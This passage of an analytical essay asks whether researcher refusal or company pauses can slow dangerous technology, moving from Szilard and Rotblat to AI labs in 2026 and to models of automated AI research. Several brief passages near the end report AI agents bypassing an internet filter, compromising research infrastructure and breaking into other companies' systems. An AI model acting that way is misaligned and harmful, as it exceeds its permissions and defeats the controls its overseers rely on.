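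He thinks that halting or relinquishing a technology tends to require a unanimous strategy, which he considers impossible in practice. In the model's terms, he expects *k* to be small and *N* to be large. He also imagines a world in which any one project could cause a catastrophe and nobody could prevent further projects. He compares this to dealing cards from a deck, where anyone who keeps dealing eventually turns up the ace of clubs.

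Slowing a technology down is less demanding. He classes it as majoritarian because the minority who carry on will have fewer people and less money. He still thinks it is hard, because building a majority can take decades and history books mostly leave out the movements that failed. Speeding up a desirable technology is only a local task, which is partly why he preferred to work on Friendly AI rather than campaign against AI.

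A majority would be enough if the work needed more than half of the people who can do it, if a government enforced the majority's decision on everybody else, or if the few who carried on could not do catastrophic damage by themselves. The last is Yudkowsky's own condition for a majoritarian strategy to work.

A small group would be enough if everyone else depended on it, as with the 30 experts in the earlier example or the only supplier of a necessary machine. But the group could delay progress only until others learned the subject or built the machine.

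### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In 1939 a few physicists tried to hold back a dangerous result before any government had asked them to. Leo Szilard had been thinking since 1933 about nuclear chain reactions, in which each atom that splits releases neutrons that split more atoms. In January 1939 he heard that neutrons could split uranium. The important unknown was how many new neutrons this released. Szilard suggested to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, that they keep the subject secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!", according to the historian Spencer Weart in *Scientists with a secret*.

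Fermi and Szilard both wanted to be cautious. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that he might later cable him about withholding results. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot that he was working on uranium, but didn't mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March Joliot and his colleagues Hans Halban and Lew Kowarski announced in *Nature* that splitting uranium released neutrons.

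The Columbia physicists had found the same thing and asked their journal to delay printing it. At the end of March, Szilard and his friends proposed a wider agreement. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, so that nobody lost credit for being first, but the journals wouldn't print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately. Two prominent British physicists promised their support, a competing group in Washington agreed to cooperate, and Niels Bohr went along despite doubting it could work.

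Joliot decided to publish, and on 7 April his team sent *Nature* an estimate that each splitting atom released between three and four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The Columbia group then gave up on secrecy. After the estimate appeared, scientists in Britain and Germany wrote to their governments about uranium, and both countries began official research.

Only two groups in the world were then doing this kind of experiment, about as few as there could be. Even so, both would have had to keep quiet, because a single publication would have ended the secret. If each had independently had a 90% chance of keeping quiet, the chance that both did would have been 81%.

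The two groups' decisions were closely linked, which made secrecy harder. Each expected the other to publish, and Joliot feared that his team would lose the credit and then the money it needed to develop nuclear power. He also believed in open science and thought that a bomb was many years away. As far as he could tell, the plan came from two refugees on the edge of Columbia's scientific community. Weart suggests that the French might have taken it more seriously if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. A news report made matters worse by mistakenly crediting an American group with a discovery that Joliot's team had made.

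A year later, a similar attempt at secrecy worked. In the spring of 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep this secret, but he agreed after George Pegram, a senior colleague, asked him too. German physicists made the measurement themselves, got it wrong and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen that they never had enough of. Keeping the result secret worked only because the Germans made this mistake.

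In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send him papers on fission before printing them. Within weeks his committee controlled all American publication on the subject, with no government involvement. The physicist Ernest Lawrence told Breit he would have opposed the idea six months earlier. By June, Germany was defeating France, which had changed many minds at once. Breit's plan also needed only a few editors to agree, rather than every author.

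It still had gaps. Just before the committee took control, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step towards making plutonium. They hadn't noticed that it had anything to do with fission, so whether they were willing to refuse made no difference. And when well-known names disappeared from the journals, Soviet physicists inferred that the United States must have a uranium project.

### Heisenberg's twelve people

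Robert Jungk's *Brighter than a Thousand Suns*, a 1956 history of the atomic scientists, contains a much more optimistic view of refusal. Jungk reports Werner Heisenberg as saying that in the summer of 1939, twelve people could still have prevented the atomic bomb by agreeing not to build it. Heisenberg later helped lead Germany's wartime uranium research, so he was presumably one of the twelve.

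He had an obvious interest in this version of events, because if a dozen physicists in several countries could have stopped the bomb together, the Allied scientists who built it share the responsibility with the Germans who didn't. Simeon (2012) notes in *Correspondence between Werner Heisenberg & Robert Jungk* that the book rests largely on interviews with the people involved. Jungk later regretted helping to spread the myth that Germany's leading physicists had passively resisted.

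Historians still disagree about what Heisenberg wanted. According to Physics Today's *The elusive truth of Farm Hall*, German scientists implied after the war that they had never intended to build a nuclear weapon. This infuriated Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific leader of the Allied mission that had rounded them up, and he published a book to correct them. The historian Mark Walker found that almost everything written on the subject went back either to Goudsmit's polemic or to Heisenberg's defence of himself. Gottstein sides with Heisenberg and thinks it is a misleading oversimplification to say that he tried and failed to build a bomb for Hitler. In an interview on the website of the German town of Haigerloch, Heisenberg recalled that his group had hesitated to ask for much money in 1942 because they feared creating too much excitement. They may have been quietly refusing, or just reluctant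 to promise something they might fail to deliver.

The number twelve is easier to assess than the motives. Weart lists the main unpublished discoveries made between June 1939 and the spring of 1940 that showed how to build a bomb. He names eleven people, including Heisenberg, and adds some unnamed groups in the Soviet Union. Twelve is a reasonable count of the people who took those steps, but it leaves out everybody who would have taken them a little later, and who would also have had to refuse.

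Nobody could have drawn up the list in advance, either. One of the eleven, Louis Turner of Princeton, sent Szilard a paper in May 1940 about producing a new element in reactors. Turner hadn't realised he was describing the easiest route to a bomb, and he agreed to delay publication only after Szilard wrote to him. A pact among twelve famous physicists in 1939 might well have left Turner out. The physicists would also have had to keep their promises through a war in which each side feared the other would get the bomb first.

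### Leaving the Manhattan Project

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, worked on the atomic bomb at Los Alamos as part of the British team because he feared that Germany would build one. *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* (Byers, 2002) reports that this fear was fading among the project's scientists by 1943, though many had begun to worry about what would happen after the war. Late in 1944 Rotblat learned that Germany had given up its attempt, and in December he left. He seems to have been the only scientist to leave the project for reasons of conscience.

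The project tested its first bomb less than seven months later. If Rotblat had been one of 1,000 equally productive scientists and λ were 0.4, his absence would have delayed the test by about two hours.

His example had little chance to spread. Security officers suspected him of planning to spy for the Soviet Union, and he agreed not to discuss his real reasons for leaving with his colleagues. He later wrote that some of them shared his concerns but stayed. Many were curious to see whether the bomb would work, others wanted to wait until the war with Japan was over, and some feared for their careers.

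In the summer of 1945 Szilard organised a petition about the use of the bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, between 65 and 150 people signed its drafts. Lilli Hornig, a chemist at Los Alamos, liked the idea but felt that the military had long since decided to use the bomb. The scientists could also no longer withhold anything that mattered, because they had nearly finished the work and the army could use the bomb without them.

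### OpenAI in November 2023

AI researchers have successfully threatened mass refusal, though not to slow AI down. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and brought him back. Altman returned less than a week after his dismissal, with a mostly new board.

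This was a refusal rate of over 90%, reached almost overnight by people who were watching each other sign. Ilya Sutskever, one of the board members who had removed Altman, signed too. Each signature made it safer for the next person to sign, so the 770 decisions were far from independent.

But the employees had unusually little to lose by refusing. Microsoft had offered to hire them all, so they could have kept doing similar research under the same leader. They had also been expecting to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put that sale in doubt. If they had all moved, OpenAI might have collapsed, but frontier research would have been delayed by little more than the time the move took. The episode is good evidence that a laboratory's staff can coordinate quickly when their interests align, but much weaker evidence that they would do so if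 refusing meant giving up both the work and the money.

### Letters and resignations in 2026

On 28 July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports 1,134 signatories that day, all at companies building frontier models. The number had grown to 1,324 by the time Willison (2026) wrote about the statement. The signatories included Sutskever, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki.

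The signatories didn't threaten to resign. They urged the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary. Many signatories might think slowing down isn't necessary yet, so we can't treat the number of signatures as the number of people ready to refuse.

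If all the signatories stopped work, algorithmic progress would slow by about 4% at λ = 0.4 if they supply a tenth of the field's effective labour, and by 24% if they supply half. The larger share isn't absurd on the concentration view, since the signatories include some of the people who decide what everyone else works on.

In Yudkowsky's terms, the signatories chose a majoritarian strategy. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes companies that may each be reluctant to slow down alone. A government could solve that by making all of them slow down, including those whose staff had signed nothing. OpenAI supported the idea, and Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a company statement that the world will need to pace AI at some point if development accelerates enough. A slowdown in one country would leave researchers elsewhere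 free to continue, which is presumably why they wanted an international effort.

A few people have gone further and left the industry. Jacob Coxon quit in September 2026 after working on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. According to The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), he said neither company was acting responsibly and AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, a safety executive at Anthropic, echoed his concern and said the risk could exceed 10% over the next decade.

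Hubinger did not resign. Other researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but this time important staff who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. People can evidently agree about the danger and still make opposite decisions about whether to refuse. Someone who works on safety may reasonably think they can do more good inside the company.

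David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, disagreed. When he resigned in October, he wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues", according to Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*. He thought OpenAI was moving too quickly between launches to take enough care. The company replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down.

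Coxon built models, whereas Robinson documented their risks, so Robinson's departure does little to slow the frontier and could make the company less careful. Any refusal on safety grounds carries some of the same risk, because the people who leave are probably more worried than those who stay. Suppose that 30 of a laboratory's 100 researchers are seriously worried and 15 of those 30 leave. The worried share of the remaining staff falls from 30% to 18%, while the pace falls by only about 6% at λ = 0.4, even if nobody replaces them.

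### "If I don't, someone else will"

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped keep neural network research alive when most of the field had given up on it, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told *The New York Times* that he consoled himself with the normal excuse that somebody else would have done his work if he hadn't.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examined this excuse in a 1975 paper, "It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It". One of his cases is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because someone else would otherwise take it. Glover also considers a related excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. He imagines a hundred armed bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one bowl, each harms somebody. If each takes one bean from every bowl, the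 villagers go just as hungry, but no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from anyone. Glover thinks it would be absurd to call the second method innocent, and argues that each bandit is responsible for a share of the harm.

At λ = 0.4, one of 1,000 equally productive people adds about 0.04% to the rate of progress. That small but nonzero contribution is a good answer to a researcher who claims not to matter because thousands of others do similar work. It doesn't answer a researcher who would be replaced tomorrow by someone equally good, because the total would then be the same.

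Whether a researcher who refuses can be replaced depends on the research step and the date. Hinton's excuse that someone else would have done his work fits his own case surprisingly poorly, since few people in the early 2000s were ready to take over his research. By 2023 the excuse was true of most people who joined a large AI laboratory, because many other qualified people wanted the same jobs.

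Even someone replaceable can cause a delay by refusing, since companies need time to find and train a successor. After OpenAI's agents broke into other companies' systems in July 2026, Altman said on a podcast that AI developers might have to pace their work so that society had time to strengthen its defenses against new capabilities. A delay of a few months could be valuable if people used it for that, but much less so otherwise. If it affected only the most careful company, it could do harm by helping a less careful one catch up.

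Replacements may also be less able. If a replacement gets 80% as much done, the project still loses a fifth of what the person who refused would have contributed. The loss could be much larger for the best researchers, especially if their replacements came from outside the frontier companies. But a replacement might be just as good at the work and less worried about its consequences.

Refusals can also spread. If each one leads to *m* others on average, and *m* is less than one, one refusal leads to a total of 1/(1 − *m*), including itself, or two if *m* is 0.5 and ten if it is 0.9. If *m* is above one, refusal can spread through much of the pool. Rotblat's silence kept *m* close to zero, while *m* must have been well above one among OpenAI's staff for a few days in 2023. Researchers who want others to join them would therefore do better to give their reasons publicly, as Coxon and Robinson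 did, and preferably to leave with other people.

Companies have their own version of the excuse, which *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* sums up as the belief that if we don't build it, they will, and that this would be worse. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting, no matter what the other does. Hofstadter (1985) describes a game in which two players who cooperate get $3 each and two who defect get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing.

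The race to AGI has this structure only if a company would still want to build AGI after its competitors had stopped. A company that thought AGI would probably kill everyone, including its own staff, wouldn't want to. It would be racing only because it expected others to race, and it would stop if it had reliable evidence that they had stopped. Joliot was in a similar position in 1939, and might have kept quiet if he had been convinced that everyone else would.

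Hofstadter hoped that people could cooperate without such evidence. He argued that players who reason the same way should expect to reach the same decision, and should therefore all cooperate. When he tried a version of the game on twenty of his friends, 14 defected. The defectors earned $43 each and the six cooperators earned $15 each, but all twenty would have earned $57 each if everyone had cooperated. Evidently a shared interest in refusing is not enough, even among clever people who can work out the payoffs, unless they can also check what the others are doing.

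Someone who refuses can help build those checks. Rotblat's departure did almost nothing to delay the bomb, but he spent much of the next sixty years campaigning against nuclear weapons. In 1957 he helped found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control in private, including how each country could verify that the other had stopped testing.

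## What changes when AI systems do the research

The refusals described so far matter because AI research needs people. A laboratory whose AI systems could do research could grow without hiring, by running more copies of the same model whenever it had spare chips. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many copies that might be. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day, and on one set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the estimate is off by up to a factor of ten. The estimate assumes that models match expert researchers and cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI uses all its computing capacity for research, leaving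 none to serve customers.

Adding 20 million researchers to a company that has 4,000 would be a 5,000-fold increase. At λ = 0.4, progress would become about 30 times as fast, though economists have only checked the formula against far slower growth.

Whether copies of an AI model strengthen the case for a few top researchers or for many ordinary ones depends on how good the model is. If it is merely competent, its owner gets a huge number of ordinary researchers. If it has the research taste of the best people alive, that taste, whose scarcity the concentration view depends on, becomes as easy to copy as any other software. Chan and colleagues note that even an enormous number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius, so a better model could be worth far more than extra copies of a worse one.

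Copies of one model may also produce the same ideas. In Epoch AI's example, extra researchers only arrive at the same two insights. That seemed doubtful for people but fits copies rather well. Giving the copies different instructions, or using models from several companies, might reduce the overlap.

### What AI researchers can do now

In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale used for this figure. Epoch AI devised the scale, which runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of Anthropic's research and development was at AL3 or higher, and none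 was at AL5.

Mint gives the starting point as under 1% in February, while the Reuters report in The Business Times, *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, gives 1% in March. The rise was steep either way, but Anthropic's own models rated the work from internal records such as Slack messages. The index also measures who does the work, not how much faster it goes. In August, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research but that it didn't yet believe the speed had doubled, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

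OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) claims that the company has an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

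OpenAI's figures also show money moving from wages to computing. At the prices customers pay, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day, and those in the top tenth by usage more than $7,000. Over 250 working days, that comes to at least $150,000 for the median researcher and $1.75 million for those in the top tenth.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent test with less favorable results. The team took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, chips for experiments and internet access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. The agents had done all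 the engineering without help, but both of their papers were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents struggled more with carrying out research than with coming up with ideas. They proposed directions close to those the authors had taken, and one paper scored 3 out of 4 for originality. But they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. AI reviewers criticised the papers over dozens of rounds and never recommended acceptance, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

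These are largely failures of research taste. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol repeated nearly all of them when given one of the same questions. However, two papers are a very small sample, the markers knew an AI had written them, and both companies have since released stronger models.

Some evidence suggests that AI judgement is improving. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison in which Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time in April 2026, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. But choosing a good next step in an existing project is easier than realising that the whole project needs to start again, and the agents in the NeurIPS test did badly at the second task.

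AI systems have become much better at reproducing published research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, a benchmark that gives a model a paper's code and data and asks it to reproduce the results. Success rates rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. So AI seems to be lowering the ability people need to reproduce research faster than the ability they need to advance it, although CORE-Bench tests an easy kind of reproduction because it supplies the original code.

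Most of the evidence on AI research inside companies comes from the companies themselves. In *When AI Builds AI*, the Georgetown University think tank CSET calls their disclosures patchy and voluntary. Forecasters most need to know how a better AI researcher changes the productivity of the research that follows, but even the better tests don't identify that effect, as *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out.

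### Whether experiments would hold the copies back

Millions of AI researchers would still have to share one supply of chips. Researchers and experiment compute would be substitutes if careful thought could replace an experiment, because more researchers could then make up for a shortage of compute. They would be complements, each of little use alone, if every idea needed a large test, however clever its author.

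A standard formula covers the whole range. If *L* is labour and *E* is experiment compute, both measured relative to today, and labour has a weight of one-third, research effort is

$$R = \left(\tfrac{1}{3}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{2}{3}E^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where a lower ρ makes the inputs stronger complements. The table shows what happens if automation multiplies labour while compute stays the same.

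| Relation between labour and compute | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes (ρ = 1) | 4 times | 334 times |
| Intermediate (ρ close to 0) | 2.2 times | 10 times |
| Complements (ρ = −1) | 1.43 times | 1.50 times |
| Fixed proportions (ρ very negative) | No change | No change |

A laboratory might struggle to tell the four cases apart with ten times the labour, but with a thousand times the labour they lead to completely different futures. Today's modest speed-ups are therefore weak evidence about what millions of copies would do.

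Whitfill and Wu tried to measure ρ from changes in the relative prices of labour and compute, but their result was inconclusive. Chan and colleagues think the answer depends on whether experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. If they do, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of AI progress happen in months or less. Better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, but they also make the frontier models more powerful, so the experiments would have to grow too.

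One worry is that small experiments may understate the value of ideas that help more at large scale. The Transformer is an example, since its advantage was much smaller in small models. But researchers already use small runs to predict the results of larger ones, and automated researchers might get better at this.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe an extreme case in which algorithms are useless without the chips to exploit them. If *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute, capability is

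$$C = \min(A, T) \times T$$

Better algorithms raise capability until *A* reaches *T*. After that, even if a million brilliant AI researchers doubled *A* every week, capability would stay at *T*² until somebody bought more chips. The example shows why past gains, made while laboratories kept buying more compute, might not continue if they stopped, though it is not a claim about how AI really works.

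People also dispute how much faster individual researchers would need to work to double a company's overall progress. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive. Anthropic thinks doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times that effect, or about a fortyfold increase. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is very sceptical of that figure and guesses that working five times as fast would be enough.

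If progress rises as a fixed power of working speed, these figures imply exponents of 0.19 and 0.43. A hundredfold increase in speed would then make progress 2.4 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and 7.3 times as fast on Redwood Research's. Neither estimate is a measurement, and the exponents don't capture the effect of people getting in each other's way, because they describe the same people working faster.

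### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

AI could make research faster without making it accelerate indefinitely. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI systems are enough to keep speeding up AI progress with no growth in human labour, chips or other outside inputs. Their condition is

$$\text{return to research} \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1$$

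where ε<sub>R,C</sub> measures how strongly research effort responds to AI capabilities, and ε<sub>C,A</sub> how strongly capabilities respond to better algorithms. They take the return to research as 1, from the rough calibration described earlier. They put ε<sub>C,A</sub> at about 6.5, using the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index, and each further doubling requires twice the research effort. The loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points double research effort, an increase of roughly 15% per point.

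The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. If AI made researchers four times as productive over that period, each point added about 9% to their productivity. Cunningham and colleagues think fourfold is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and even a doubling would mean about 4% per point. Reaching the threshold would have required a more than tenfold gain over those 16 points.

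They therefore conclude that the feedback isn't yet strong enough, but the 9% is an average over a period in which the effect was growing. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for internal coding AI had risen a hundredfold in six months. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

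Chan and colleagues also work out what might happen if AI did all the research. They assume that every improvement in software increases the automated workforce proportionally, and ignore limits on compute and data. Progress then accelerates if λ is greater than β, the exponent for how quickly problems get harder. Estimates from three areas of AI research put the ratio λ/β between 1.2 and 1.9, although two of the three 90% ranges include values below 1. Averaging the estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With those values, each doubling of software quality would take 76% as long as the one before, and after about 17 months progress would be ten times as fast as today.

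A λ of 1.40 means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress, the opposite of a parallelisation penalty. That is hard to believe of millions of copies of one model. If the ratio stayed the same but λ were 0.4, each doubling would take 93% as long as the last, and the tenfold speed-up would take about four and a half years. Software would also have to improve nearly a billionfold, compared with a few hundredfold in the original calculation, and might reach a physical limit first. A heavy parallelisation penalty could therefore turn an explosion into a long acceleration even if chips were never scarce.

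### How the refusal pool changes

Partial automation could make a few people matter more. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude produces so much code that human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. This is an example of Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the slower parts take up most of the time.

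Suppose AI does four-fifths of a laboratory's work ten times as fast as people did, while people still choose experiments and check results, the other fifth, at their old speed. A project that took 100 days now takes 28, including 20 for the human part. If half the people leave and the human part takes twice as long, the project takes 48 days and the pace falls by 42%.

Losing people slows research much less if AI can do everything they do. If AI already supplies three-quarters of the effective labour and half the people leave, effective labour falls by only an eighth, and at λ = 0.4 the pace falls by 5%. Researchers who want to refuse may therefore have the most influence while AI can do most of the engineering but people still have to judge the work, and much less once AI can do both.

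The Decoder reports that in one of Anthropic's scenarios, people keep directing AI development while companies of 100 do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. A group of 100 is small enough to make organising a refusal worthwhile. But the company can also hire the people least likely to refuse and pay them extremely well.

If AI systems no longer needed human researchers, whoever owned the chips and approved the training runs would decide whether to go ahead. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the work of a state lets someone seize power with the cooperation of fewer people. Similarly, a chief executive who didn't need researchers wouldn't have to persuade them to go ahead.

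When AI systems do the research, the heads of the frontier laboratories could refuse to continue it, and cloud companies and data centre operators could refuse to host it. In May 2026 Epoch AI reported that the frontier laboratories did not yet use most of the world's AI compute, so if all of them stopped, others would still have the chips to continue, provided they had good enough models. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare ways to pause particular research workloads with the operators' help, but they warn that a government could abuse these powers to slow down every company except one it favoured.

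### When companies stopped their own work

OpenAI shut down the service it used to run training environments on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It later restored the service with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Anthropic said at the end of August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. In September, the Press Trust of India reported that an agent at OpenAI had bypassed an internet filter during training and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models.

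At each company, the few executives who control the chips could stop this work in a day, whereas a campaign to get hundreds of researchers to refuse might never succeed.

Restricting work on one model may stop less research than it first appears to. On 7 August OpenAI restricted work on GPT-6 Astra because of early evidence that it might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the chips it allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the decrease, so the total amount of training hardly changed. OpenAI said this was consistent with researchers moving some of their work to models that the new rules didn't cover. The restriction could still have been useful, since some of that work may have been less dangerous.

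A pause at one company does even less to restrain the others, which keep their own chips, staff and plans. A company gaining 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index would lose about 0.6 points of progress if it stopped completely for two weeks, and OpenAI's stop was far from complete. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI tied for first place on the Artificial Analysis index with 53 points, five ahead of Meta, so the highest score would still have been 53 if OpenAI had closed then.

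Several other companies are close enough to take the lead. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), four companies were within 25 points of each other in March on a rating based on people's votes for the better of two answers. A 25-point lead means people prefer the leader's answer only about 54% of the time.

A longer pause by a leading company could slow its rivals slightly, since they learn from its releases and some train on its outputs. But it would also send them customers, investors and impatient staff. OpenAI's leadership has shown the difficulty of slowing down. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company described how AI was accelerating its research over the same September weekend that Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry and mandatory safety rules.

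The executives don't agree on how to slow down together. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted government regulation and a broader slowdown, while Sam Altman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would pace themselves safely. President Trump called fears about the technology "a hoax" and rejected new rules. Still, a few companies can negotiate more easily than thousands of researchers can, and inspectors can find a large data centre more easily than they can track what each researcher is working on.

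### If anyone could download a researcher

A capable open-weight model would take much of this power away from executives, because anyone with chips could use it as a research staff, including people who could never have worked at a frontier laboratory. Chan and colleagues' central estimate is that an organisation with a thousandth of OpenAI's computing power for running models could run 20,000 expert-level AI researchers.

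The parallelisation penalty would help small organisations here, since a company with 1,000 times the labour and compute of a small one would progress only about 16 times as fast if λ = 0.4, or 178 times as fast if λ = 0.75.

Releasing an expert-level AI researcher with open weights would also change what Yudkowsky's law measures. Anyone who downloaded it would need far less intelligence to do dangerous work, so the minimum IQ might fall by dozens of points in a single day. They would still have to pay for the chips, so money would become the scarce input.

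But open-weight models trail the frontier by several months, and that lag would matter more if progress sped up. If AI progress were ten times as fast, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at today's pace. The leading companies would also have more reason to keep their best models to themselves if they earned more by using an automated researcher to improve the next model than by using it to serve customers.

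Research ability is most likely to spread if developers keep releasing strong models' weights within months, small experiments reliably predict how new ideas will work at large scale, and the leaders don't accelerate too fast for others to catch up. If any of these conditions fails, control is more likely to stay with a few owners of computing power.

Both could happen at once, with thousands of groups able to reproduce last year's results while only a few companies could work at the frontier. The owners of the largest data centres could then delay a dangerous new capability by refusing to train models that have it. If one of them trained such a model anyway and released the weights, the owners could do very little to control how people used the copies they downloaded.
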